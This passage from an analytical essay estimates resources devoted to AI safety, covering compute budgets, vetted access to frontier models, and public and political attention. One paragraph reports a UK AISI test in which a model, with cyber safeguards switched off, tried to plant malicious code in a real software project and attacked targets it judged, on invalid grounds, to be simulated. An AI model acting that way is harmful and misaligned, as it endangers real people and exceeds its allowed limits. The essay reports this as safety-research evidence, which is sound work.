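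The most systematic evidence is rather old. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, carried out for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). From a list of about 31,000 people, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
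| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. When asked what government help would be useful, 325 chose grants and 268 chose compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like being able to decide how to spend grant money. That preference is also a reason to value compute grants at less than the market price of renting the same compute.

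A minority of researchers have needs that differ from these averages. Those who used the most compute were the most worried about not having enough, and CSET reports that they were more likely to make compute their first budget priority.

The survey is weak evidence about AI safety in 2026 because it covered AI research in general and took place before ChatGPT was released. Of the respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. Companies have since bought far more compute, and Epoch AI still describes its growth as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. To study behavior found only in large models, a safety researcher now has to run much larger models than in 2022 and compete for chips with companies that serve a billion users.

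Some kinds of safety research need much more compute than others. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. One common method is to run the model on a large amount of text, record its internal activity, and train a second network to find patterns in the recording. This takes more compute for larger models, so a group that can study a small model on a few chips may need a large cluster to use the method on a frontier model. Somebody working on a mathematical theory of AI behaviour may need almost no compute.

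A shortage of chips can also use up researchers' time. An older post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, describes groups outside industry spending many hours running small servers and dealing with university bureaucracy. A grant of well-managed compute would save them some of that time, so valuing the grant at the compute's rental price leaves out part of its benefit.

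People in the field disagree about how much to spend on compute. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *At what level of compute spending*, one participant worried that safety researchers spend large sums on experiments without checking how these would reduce the risk. Another would give very little charitable money to such experiments, because AI companies already do many of them and he doesn't expect them to address the fundamental difficulties. A third doubted that a $10,000 compute bill could make any worthwhile safety project not worth doing, since the people cost far more.

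The worry about large bills and the reply that people cost more are compatible because they involve very different amounts of money. At $2.95 an hour, $10,000 rents one H100 for 20 weeks. That is small compared with the $269,000 a year that the nonprofit researcher described earlier costs her employer. But an experiment on 100 of these chips would cost about as much in three weeks as her $150,000 annual salary. For the larger experiment, it makes sense to ask whether another researcher would be more useful.

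A resource total should include only the compute that researchers use, because free compute can go unused. A commenter on *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* described a Google programme that gave researchers free time on its chips. Many didn't use it because they couldn't afford the other cloud services they needed, which cost less than $500 a month, even though the chip time was worth more than $50,000 a month. Counting the time on offer would credit each of these researchers with more than $50,000 a month for experiments they never ran.

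### Compute inside AI companies

Some of the best evidence that a shortage of compute can hold back safety research comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the OpenAI team co-led by Jan Leike. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The team published some research, but one interviewee said the shortage had prevented its more ambitious work. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. The company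 didn't respond to Kahn's questions. A New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew in 2026, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The amounts are very different. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had as much computing power as 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If we use that as a rough figure for the compute it had secured by July, the first year's allocation would be:

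| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents in the first year | Rent at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,600 | $532 million |
| 5% every year | 5,150 | $133 million |
| 1% at first, most in the fourth year | 1,030 | $27 million |

While the team existed, the reported 1–2% would have been consistent with the last reading, but OpenAI closed the team before the larger allocations were due. At these rents, 1–2% comes to $27 million to $53 million a year, or $1.1 million to $2.1 million for each of 25 people. If the percentage refers to the number of chips, the true value is lower, because old chips do less. Even so, the team probably had far more compute per person than most nonprofits, though its members considered it too little for the work they wanted to do.

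The share of a company's compute that goes to safety indicates how much priority the company gives safety compared with products and more powerful models. The amount determines how many experiments its safety researchers can run. When a company grows quickly, the share can fall while the amount rises, as Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show.

| End of year | OpenAI's total (H100-equivalents) | 20% of the total | 20,600 as a share of the total |
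|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20,600 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 77,200 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 340,000 | 1.2% |

If a safety team had kept 20,600 H100-equivalents from 2023 to 2025, its capacity would have stayed the same while its share of OpenAI's compute fell from 20% to 1.2%. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured when it made the pledge, so in 2025 it could have met even the most generous reading with just over 1% of its chips.

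Neglectedness depends on the amount of compute already going to safety, because an extra dollar adds to that amount. Safety's share of a company's compute matters for tractability. If the company's models grow along with its compute, the same tests take more compute to run, so a fixed amount of safety compute may achieve less each year. An analyst should adjust the tractability estimate for this, not the resource total.

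Any percentage also needs a clear denominator. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers. It spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI, so one percent of the total would be $160 million, while one percent of the research and training half would be about $80 million. Epoch AI also warns that spending isn't the same as computing done, because research and large training runs often use chips with different efficiency.

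The uncertainty about company compute is much larger than the uncertainty about grants. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, each 1% of that spending that goes to safety research is worth nearly $400 million a year, about a fifth of the total on Manifund's list. An analyst who guesses 1% when the true figure is 5% would leave out around $1.6 billion a year. The company could be giving up even more than it spends if it turns customers away for lack of chips, which is the kind of loss Gan's model measures.

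### Rules for counting compute

Several laws and proposed laws apply only to AI models whose cost or compute use exceeds a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules to stop companies from avoiding such laws by underreporting these figures. A company that wants credit for its safety work has an incentive to overreport them instead, but most of the rules can be adapted.

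| Rule for regulating AI models | Equivalent for a total of safety effort |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer used to produce the system | Include failed and repeated safety experiments |
| Leave out open resources that the developer got for free | Leave out the cost of training an open model that researchers study |
| Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society | Count this work |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Use market rents where records are missing |
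| Require itemised reports | List each activity and the reason for counting it as safety |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Report dollars and chip-hours separately |
| Update the standards regularly | Update rents at least once a year |

The rule about counting everything is a response to figures like the $6 million often quoted for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs were part of V3's training data. For safety research, counting costs this far back would overstate the effort. If a team spends $50,000 testing a model that cost $1 billion to train for customers, including the training cost would make the safety effort look about 20,000 times as large as it is.

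The exemption for risk reduction is the most useful rule here. It covers filtering images of child abuse out of training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. If regulators required companies to list their exempt activities and justify each one, anyone could add up the compute on the list.

Such a sum would still include some work that isn't for safety and leave out some that is. Companies could claim that ordinary product work was for safety to stay below a legal threshold, so Casper and colleagues want auditable justifications. But the exemption leaves out any safety work, including training, that also makes the model more capable. An analyst could give one total with this mixed work and another without it. Both totals would miss some work on AI risk and include work on some harms, such as ordinary crime, that many people in AI safety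 don't count as part of their problem.

Separate figures for cost and compute are useful because one can change without the other. Casper and colleagues give the example of training data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute if a machine generates it, and expensive but takes no compute if people write it. In the CSET survey, academics reported spending much less on compute than researchers in industry, but using about the same number of chip-hours. Gelles and colleagues suggest that some academics report spending nothing because their university has already paid for the machines, and that others get discounts from cloud companies. Counting only dollars would make their work look smaller than it is.

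Suppose the charity with a $2 million budget spends $20,000 of it on renting H100s at the market rent. A cloud company donates another 10,000 H100-hours, and the charity's staff use 8,000 of them to study an open model. The analyst adds $23,600 for the 8,000 hours used, for a total of $2,023,600. The analyst doesn't add the $20,000, which is already in the budget, or count the 2,000 unused hours or the cost of training the model. In a separate column, the analyst records about 14,800 H100-hours, 6,800 of them rented and 8,000 donated. If rents double the next year and the charity does the same work, the dollar total will rise even though the number of hours stays the same.

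## Valuing access to frontier models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that have the same underlying model and the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only applicants Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

A group that is short of chips can usually rent more if it pays enough, but a group that Anthropic turns down can't get access to the company's Mythos models by offering a higher price. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after it announced the first Mythos model. Anthropic reviews applications for its least restricted cybersecurity tier together with the US government.

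### What each level of access allows

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | Example of a safety study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Measure how often a model gives dangerous advice |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Check whether training against one bad behaviour also reduces others |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps a model writes out before it acts | Find out how a model justified a harmful action |
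| Fewer safeguards | Use a version that refuses less | Measure whether the model could carry out a cyberattack |
| Weights | Inspect and change the numbers that determine how the model works | Switch off part of the network and see whether a behaviour disappears |
| Unreleased models | Test a model before the public can use it | Look for ways around a safety filter before launch |

These levels of access can't be ranked in a single order, because they differ both in which model a researcher can use and in what the researcher may do with it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights, can fine-tune and inspect it freely, but the model may be weaker than those at the frontier. A government tester may have access to an unreleased frontier model but only be able to query it.

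One recent study needed several kinds of access at once. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 when the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the test in simulation and read the model's reasoning. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team could probably have learned little of this from ordinary queries to Fable, because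 Fable's safeguards block most such work.

Access before release is also useful because it lets a developer fix weaknesses before the public can exploit them. For example, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block misuse, on models such as Claude Opus 4, before the company deployed them.

### How access stood in 2026

In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity, and by early June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was similarly vetting security researchers for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

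Even a publicly released model could be withdrawn. On 12 June, days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic complied by suspending Fable for every customer. The government later lifted the order.

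UK AISI recently lost some of its access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give the institute the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic didn't explain the decision to ITPro, but eWeek reports that the company was working to expand access.

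Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK testers until American officials had examined them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy might explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. That test would be consistent with the policy if American officials had already finished examining Astra.

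The US government then dropped the request, The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the same day that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). UK AISI's budget hadn't protected its access, even though Bloomberg, cited by Stan, describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

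### Cybersecurity access is separate

Most of the growth in vetted access has been for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service.

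These permissions let people use a model to find flaws in other software. AI safety researchers more often want to study the model itself, for example to learn whether it deceives its overseers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists but doesn't mention safety researchers. An individual bug hunter can apply for the lowest cyber tier and expect a decision in about two days. A university group studying deception would have to make a private arrangement, as UK AISI did.

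In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit staff access without the safeguards. He sees no reason to refuse them once the company has checked who they are. This is slightly overstated, because someone could steal a trustworthy researcher's account. But Anthropic accepts this risk for individual bug hunters, so it could presumably vet safety researchers too.

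An analyst who counts defence against AI-assisted hacking as work on AI risk could list the cyber permissions separately. In June, 200 organisations had Mythos, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how many people could study it for signs of deception.

### The price of the queries

The simplest way to value access is by the price of the queries. Anthropic charges $8 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends to Mythos 5.2 and $40 for each million it produces. A study that sends 500 million tokens and receives 100 million costs $8,000. The same study also costs $8,000 on Fable, so this method assigns no value to the permission to use Mythos.

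That is about right for some research. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable and Mythos scored nearly the same (74.6% and 75.3%) because Fable's safeguards seldom interfered. Those safeguards would block a study of cyberattacks, so the permission may determine whether that study happens. The price is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. It measures the computing, which an analyst should count like any other query credits.

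### The same study on an open-weight model

Access can also be valued by estimating what it would cost to do the same research without a developer's permission, using open-weight models. These are now close enough to the frontier for this to be realistic for many studies. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

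Suppose a study of Mythos would be worth $200,000 to the field and cost $58,000, including $8,000 for queries. The same study on an open-weight model would cost $80,000, because the researchers would have to run the model themselves, and would be worth only $140,000, because the results would apply less well to frontier models.

| | Mythos | Open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the results | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
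| Cost of the study | $58,000 | $80,000 | $22,000 |
| Value minus cost | $142,000 | $60,000 | $82,000 |

The permission is worth $82,000. Comparing only the costs would give $22,000 and leave out the value lost by running the substitute study, which is usually harder to estimate.

How much a team loses by not having access to a frontier model depends on its research question. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in other companies' models, so a team without Mythos might have discovered the general problem. But it couldn't have discovered that the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, which is what Anthropic and its customers most needed to know. Some abilities don't appear in weaker models. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes a researcher who wondered whether it was worth studying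 how a model does something it can't do well. The gap was wider then, but a four-month lag still matters for an ability that first appears in the newest model.

### A job at a lab

Researchers can also get access by joining the company that owns the model. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers and found that 26 of the 37 from company researchers used only models their own organisation had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. The sample exaggerates the role of companies because it began with papers from five AI organisations and added others that cited them, but the difference is too large for this to be the only cause.

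The pay researchers would give up for this access could serve as its price. Suppose the nonprofit researcher described earlier would accept $500,000 a year from a lab that let her study its unreleased models, but would want $600,000 from one that didn't. Access is then worth $100,000 a year to her.

That difference would be hard to observe in real salaries, because labs tend to offer access together with higher pay, more compute and well-informed colleagues. So an accepted offer doesn't show how much the access contributed. The $100,000 also reflects her own interests, including her career prospects, and a lab may direct her to work that uses its models less than she had hoped. The figure doesn't cover research the lab wouldn't want, such as a critical audit of its own products. And if the total already includes what the lab pays her, adding $100,000 for access would count the salary she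 gave up as extra effort.

### The shadow price of a study

The shadow price of access comes closest to measuring what access is worth for reducing risk. It is the value of what a team can do with access, minus the value of the best thing it could do without it. The difference can be large. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead.

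Suppose two researchers spend three months on a study that requires an unreleased model and is worth $400,000. Without the model, they would spend that time on another study worth $150,000. The shadow price of access is the difference, $250,000, ignoring the cost of queries. Crediting access with the full $400,000 would overstate its value, because the researchers would have done the other study without it.

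Somebody has to guess both values before either study exists, so the result is likely to be very imprecise. It also applies to only one team, because the same access is worth nothing to a group with no time to use it and much less to a second group that plans the same experiments.

Adding up access at its shadow price, the value of one more permission, can also make the resource total rise when fewer teams can study a model. Suppose a company gives access to all 20 interested teams. One more permission is worth nothing because nobody is waiting for it, so the 20 permissions add nothing to the total. The company then withdraws access from 18 of the teams. One more permission is now worth $250,000, so the two remaining permissions add $500,000.

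### Conditions attached to access

Whichever of these values an analyst uses, the conditions attached to a permission reduce it. The published terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* give examples of such conditions, although its members are security professionals. By default, members may use the models only for their own organisation's security work, and they usually have to let Anthropic retain their data. The upper two tiers are limited to 75 and 25 approved users. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

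Data retention poses an extra risk for safety research. A company that keeps a tester's prompts could learn what the test measures and train its next model to pass it. Losing access halfway through a study could waste months of work, and even an unannounced change of model version could make the results impossible to reproduce.

Limits on publication can be more costly. The analyst should subtract the loss they cause from the value of the study before subtracting the value of what the team could have done instead. If the company can delay the $400,000 study, and the delay makes the results 25% less useful, the study is worth $300,000 and the value of access falls from $250,000 to $150,000, or by 40%. If meeting the company's security requirements costs another $30,000, the value of access falls to $120,000. If a limit made the results 63% less useful, the team would be better off refusing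 access and doing the other study.

Delays matter more when models change quickly. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a three-month delay would hold back results about Mythos 5.1 until Mythos 5.2 was already in use.

A right to block publication does harm beyond the papers that are blocked. The company is most likely to block results that make it look bad, so readers would have to discount the favourable results it allows. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that an independent body mediate researchers' access. This would make it harder for a company to select friendly researchers, though it wouldn't by itself stop the company from blocking publication.

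Missing information about a model also makes access less useful. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's behaviour by its training on human feedback. After publication, the author learned that the developer hadn't trained that model on human feedback.

### Leaving access out of the sum

Given these problems, an analyst could treat access as a condition that changes what money and people can achieve, and give it no dollar value in the total. In the formula I × T ÷ R, access would affect tractability (T) but not resources (R).

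Suppose a field spends $10 million a year, and 30% of its output comes from work that needs restricted models. If a company withdraws access and this halves the output of that work, the field's total output falls by 15%. A donor's next dollar also achieves 15% less if it supports the same mix of work. Treating access as a condition gives this answer, because T falls by 15% and R stays at $10 million.

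An analyst who had valued access at $2 million and added it to R would see her total fall from $12 million to $10 million. The next dollar would then seem 20% more valuable, even though its real value had fallen. She could correct this by lowering T as well, but then adding the $2 million to R would have served no purpose.

The total should, by contrast, include anything that cash could have bought. If the company had stopped giving out free query credits instead, researchers could have paid for the same queries, and the next dollar might well have become more useful. The total should therefore include credits but not permissions. It should also include whatever a company spends to provide access. If two of its engineers work for three months on a secure system for outside testers, that adds half an FTE, or what their time cost the company.

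The same rule applies to people who try to get access for others. Someone who spends a year persuading a company to admit ten research teams adds one FTE to the total. If each permission is worth $250,000, her work could be worth as much as $2.5 million to the field, but that value appears in what the teams achieve. A company deciding which team to admit next still needs shadow prices, because it is allocating the permissions themselves.

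Putting access into a single tractability estimate hides differences between groups. Losing access to Mythos matters a great deal to a team that tests frontier models and hardly at all to a mathematician. The donor in the example could avoid the 15% loss by funding only work that doesn't need restricted models. The total she uses should therefore come with a dated list of which groups can study which models, at what level and on what conditions. UK AISI's entry for new Anthropic models would have changed twice between the end of August and mid-October, even if the institute's budget and staff had stayed the same.

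## Whether political and public attention counts as a resource

80,000 Hours' scoring table values an active supporter at $100 a year, so it treats public backing as a resource like money or staff. AI had plenty of public attention by late 2026, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults held that view. These adults, about 170 million people, would add nothing to the total if none of them were active supporters and $17 billion a year if all of them were. The higher figure is roughly nine times the $1.85 billion on Manifund's list for 2026.

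Public attention is the time and thought that ordinary people give to a subject, and political attention is the time that legislators and officials give to it. Either could relate to a total of resources in four ways.

| View | What attention is | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Something people use to solve the problem, like labour | Convert it and add it |
| Result | Something that money and staff produce | Leave it out, because the total already includes its cost |
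| Condition | Something that makes money and staff more or less useful | Leave it out and adjust tractability |
| Forecast | A sign of money and staff to come | Leave it out until they arrive |

Whether political and public attention counts as a resource depends on whether it is scarce, whether anyone can direct it, whether using it leaves less for other things, and whether the total already includes it.

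### Attention as a kind of labour

In his 2021 estimate of effective altruism's money and people, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours mentioned political capital, reputation and public support as further resources, and proposed thinking of them as "a special type of labour". This is appealing because a member in a senior position at the White House would count as one FTE in a headcount, yet Todd suggested in the same article that such a person could achieve what might take thousands of others.

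Attention is scarce. *infoglut* (McCarty, 2004) quotes a 1978 article in which the economist Herbert Simon called it "a major scarce resource". According to the bank UBS, Simon also proposed measuring attention in time, because a message takes up its recipient's time. FTEs measure time too, so his work gives the input view some support.

Attention is severely scarce in government. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that interest groups, think tanks and agencies give American policymakers too much information. Attention to one problem "almost always consumes precious agenda space", and may unintentionally push another problem aside. Jonathan Lewallen similarly argues in *Policy & Politics* (2026) that when Congress attends to a few issues, others go unaddressed.

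A committee hearing on AI looks a lot like an input, since the committee's time is scarce, its chair can direct it, and a morning spent on AI isn't available for anything else. But we can already count this work as labour. If three congressional aides each spend half a year on an AI safety bill, they add 1.5 FTE. If ten senators each spend 20 hours on it, they add about 0.1 FTE. The senators' hours may matter far more than the aides' months, just as a month of work with an unreleased model may matter far more than a month without one. In both cases, the extra value appears in what the field achieves, not in the amount of effort.

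The input view is weaker for public attention. Nobody can assign 170 million people to a task, and telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast isn't work on the problem. Writing to representatives or knocking on doors is work, and supporters' hours spent on it count as volunteer labour. At the standard American volunteer rate of $36.14 an hour, 80,000 Hours' rate of $100 would suit a supporter who gives a little under three hours a year, but an analyst who knows the hours can count them directly.

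### Attention that somebody paid for

Suppose an advocacy group spends its $3 million budget on advertisements and on staff who brief journalists, and gains two million active supporters as a result. Valuing each supporter at $100 would add $200 million to a total that already includes the $3 million. A total that counts research at its cost doesn't also add the value of the papers it produces, so it shouldn't add the value of the support that advocacy produces.

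This is the best argument for the result view, and it determines how to count lobbyists and advocacy staff. A lobbyist who costs her employer $200,000 a year counts as either $200,000 or one FTE. The meetings she arranges add nothing to the total, but an official who then spends months drafting a law adds their own labour.

However, a lot of attention costs the field almost nothing. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop*. No safety organisation paid for those views, so the total doesn't already include them. That alone isn't a reason to add them, because something can help the field without being effort, just as rain helps a farmer without being labour.

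### When attention makes other work more useful

The condition view gets its strongest support from the political scientist John Kingdon. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: problems, policies and politics. Sometimes a policy window, a brief chance to bring the three together, opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013), in *Multiple streams analysis*, add that attention to a problem can shift dramatically, but policy may do so only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem. According to the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a window can close because a crisis passes, a key person leaves or people fail to agree on a single proposal.

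Suppose several groups spend $10 million a year drafting and promoting AI safety laws. In an ordinary year, another $100,000 raises the chance that a good law passes by 0.1 percentage points. While a policy window is open, it raises the chance by 1 percentage point. In the formula I × T ÷ R, the window multiplies tractability (T) by ten, but resources (R) stay the same because the groups' spending hasn't changed.

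An analyst who valued the attention at $10 million and added it to R would get a total of $20 million. She would conclude that the next $100,000 was worth half as much as before and would raise the chance by only 0.05 points, a twentieth of the true figure.

Attention can also make some work less useful. If most people already think AI is developing too fast, a campaign to spread that view has fewer people left to reach, and they are probably harder to convince. A donor who funds only publicity could reasonably treat existing public concern as a measure of how much has already been done. Attention makes her work less tractable, though it may help someone drafting a law.

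The events of September 2026 fit Kingdon's account, because many people recognised a problem but the politics hadn't changed. Leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump objected because he feared that China would gain an advantage. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

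No fixed multiplier would capture the effects of attention. Jones and Baumgartner find that government policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. The same warning may lead to action when few issues compete for attention but not when the agenda is full. Governments also overreact to vague signals, so attention can lead to bad laws as well as good ones. Jones and Baumgartner believe the United States overreacted in this way when it attacked Iraq.

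### What attention predicts

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle in American public attention. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who believe society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much money and sacrifice a solution would require, and many become discouraged, frightened or bored. Attention moves to another issue, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlasted public interest in the War on Poverty.

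This supports the forecast view. The attention fades, so a total that included it at its peak would soon be far too high. But some of the money and staff it attracts will remain, and later totals will include them.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. These changes tended to peak with public concern or just after it. In the policy areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was 66% higher afterwards on average.

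The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" runs until mid-1982. Per year, changes in welfare organisations rose from about 1.0 before the peak decade to 2.0 after it, but changes in transportation fell from 2.2 to 1.8. They also counted mergers and closures as activity, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean more money or staff.

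AI may not follow Downs's cycle closely. He expected it mainly for problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. Data centre noise fits that description fairly well, but losing control of advanced AI would harm everyone, and 115 million views suggest that people find the subject interesting.

Attention can also be a poor predictor of growth over a few years. Todd thought search volume and similar measures were worth watching because they might indicate future growth, but considered them less important than committed money and people. Around 2017, the effective altruism movement shifted effort from reaching new people to finding jobs for those already interested. Media coverage and web traffic levelled off, yet the number of committed members kept growing. Todd expected that growth to stop once the movement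 ran out of moderately interested people to recruit.

Counting attention before it leads to work also risks counting effort twice. If Coxon's post leads 50 people to take safety jobs in 2027, they will add 50 FTE to that year's total. Adding their expected work to the 2026 total as well would be the same mistake as counting a pledge before the money is spent.

### Attention to other aspects of AI

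On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, by a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters backed some form of restriction in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and in a poll there the month before, 71% of people favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

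Most of these voters seem to have been worried about things other than losing control of AI. Trapnell mentions concerns about water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger about utility bills and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers.

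The votes could still affect AI risk as a by-product. If companies can't build elsewhere, they will have less compute for training more powerful models. Safety researchers might also pay more to rent chips. Either effect belongs in the estimate of tractability, as do the effects of other indirect effort.

Attention to a technology can also switch between favorable and unfavorable. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of nuclear power, which Americans associated with progress in the 1950s but with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and weapons by the 1960s. Counting articles about nuclear power wouldn't have shown whether the attention was helping or hurting the industry.

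The AI poll similarly doesn't show what respondents would give up for any one priority, because they could call all of them very important. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and that the same share want it to prioritise protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

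More attention could make a law harder to pass if the subject becomes partisan. Suppose each party has 50 senators, a bill needs 60 votes, and 32 senators from each party support it. The bill passes with 64 votes. If public debate raises support to 48 in one party but cuts it to 10 in the other, the bill fails with 58. The poll showed little sign of a partisan split, because people in both parties were concerned and few thought either party handled AI better. But in two Senate races, the winning Democrats attacked their opponents over data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his rival "the face of data centers", and in South Carolina, Annie Andrews called hers "Data Center Darline".

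### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 campaign. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

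Adding the whole $79 million to a total for AI safety would count money spent to defeat candidates who favour regulation. Subtracting the opposing money isn't right either. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him. Subtraction leaves $6.9 million. If both sides had spent $15 million, the total would be zero, and under logarithmic returns the next dollar would look infinitely valuable.

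A more sensible answer comes from a simple model in which a candidate's chance of winning equals the supporting side's share of the money. Another $1 million for Bores would then have raised his chance by about 1.5 percentage points given what the two sides actually spent, and by about 1.6 points if each side had spent $15 million. In this model, opposing money changes how much the next dollar achieves, so it should count as part of tractability.

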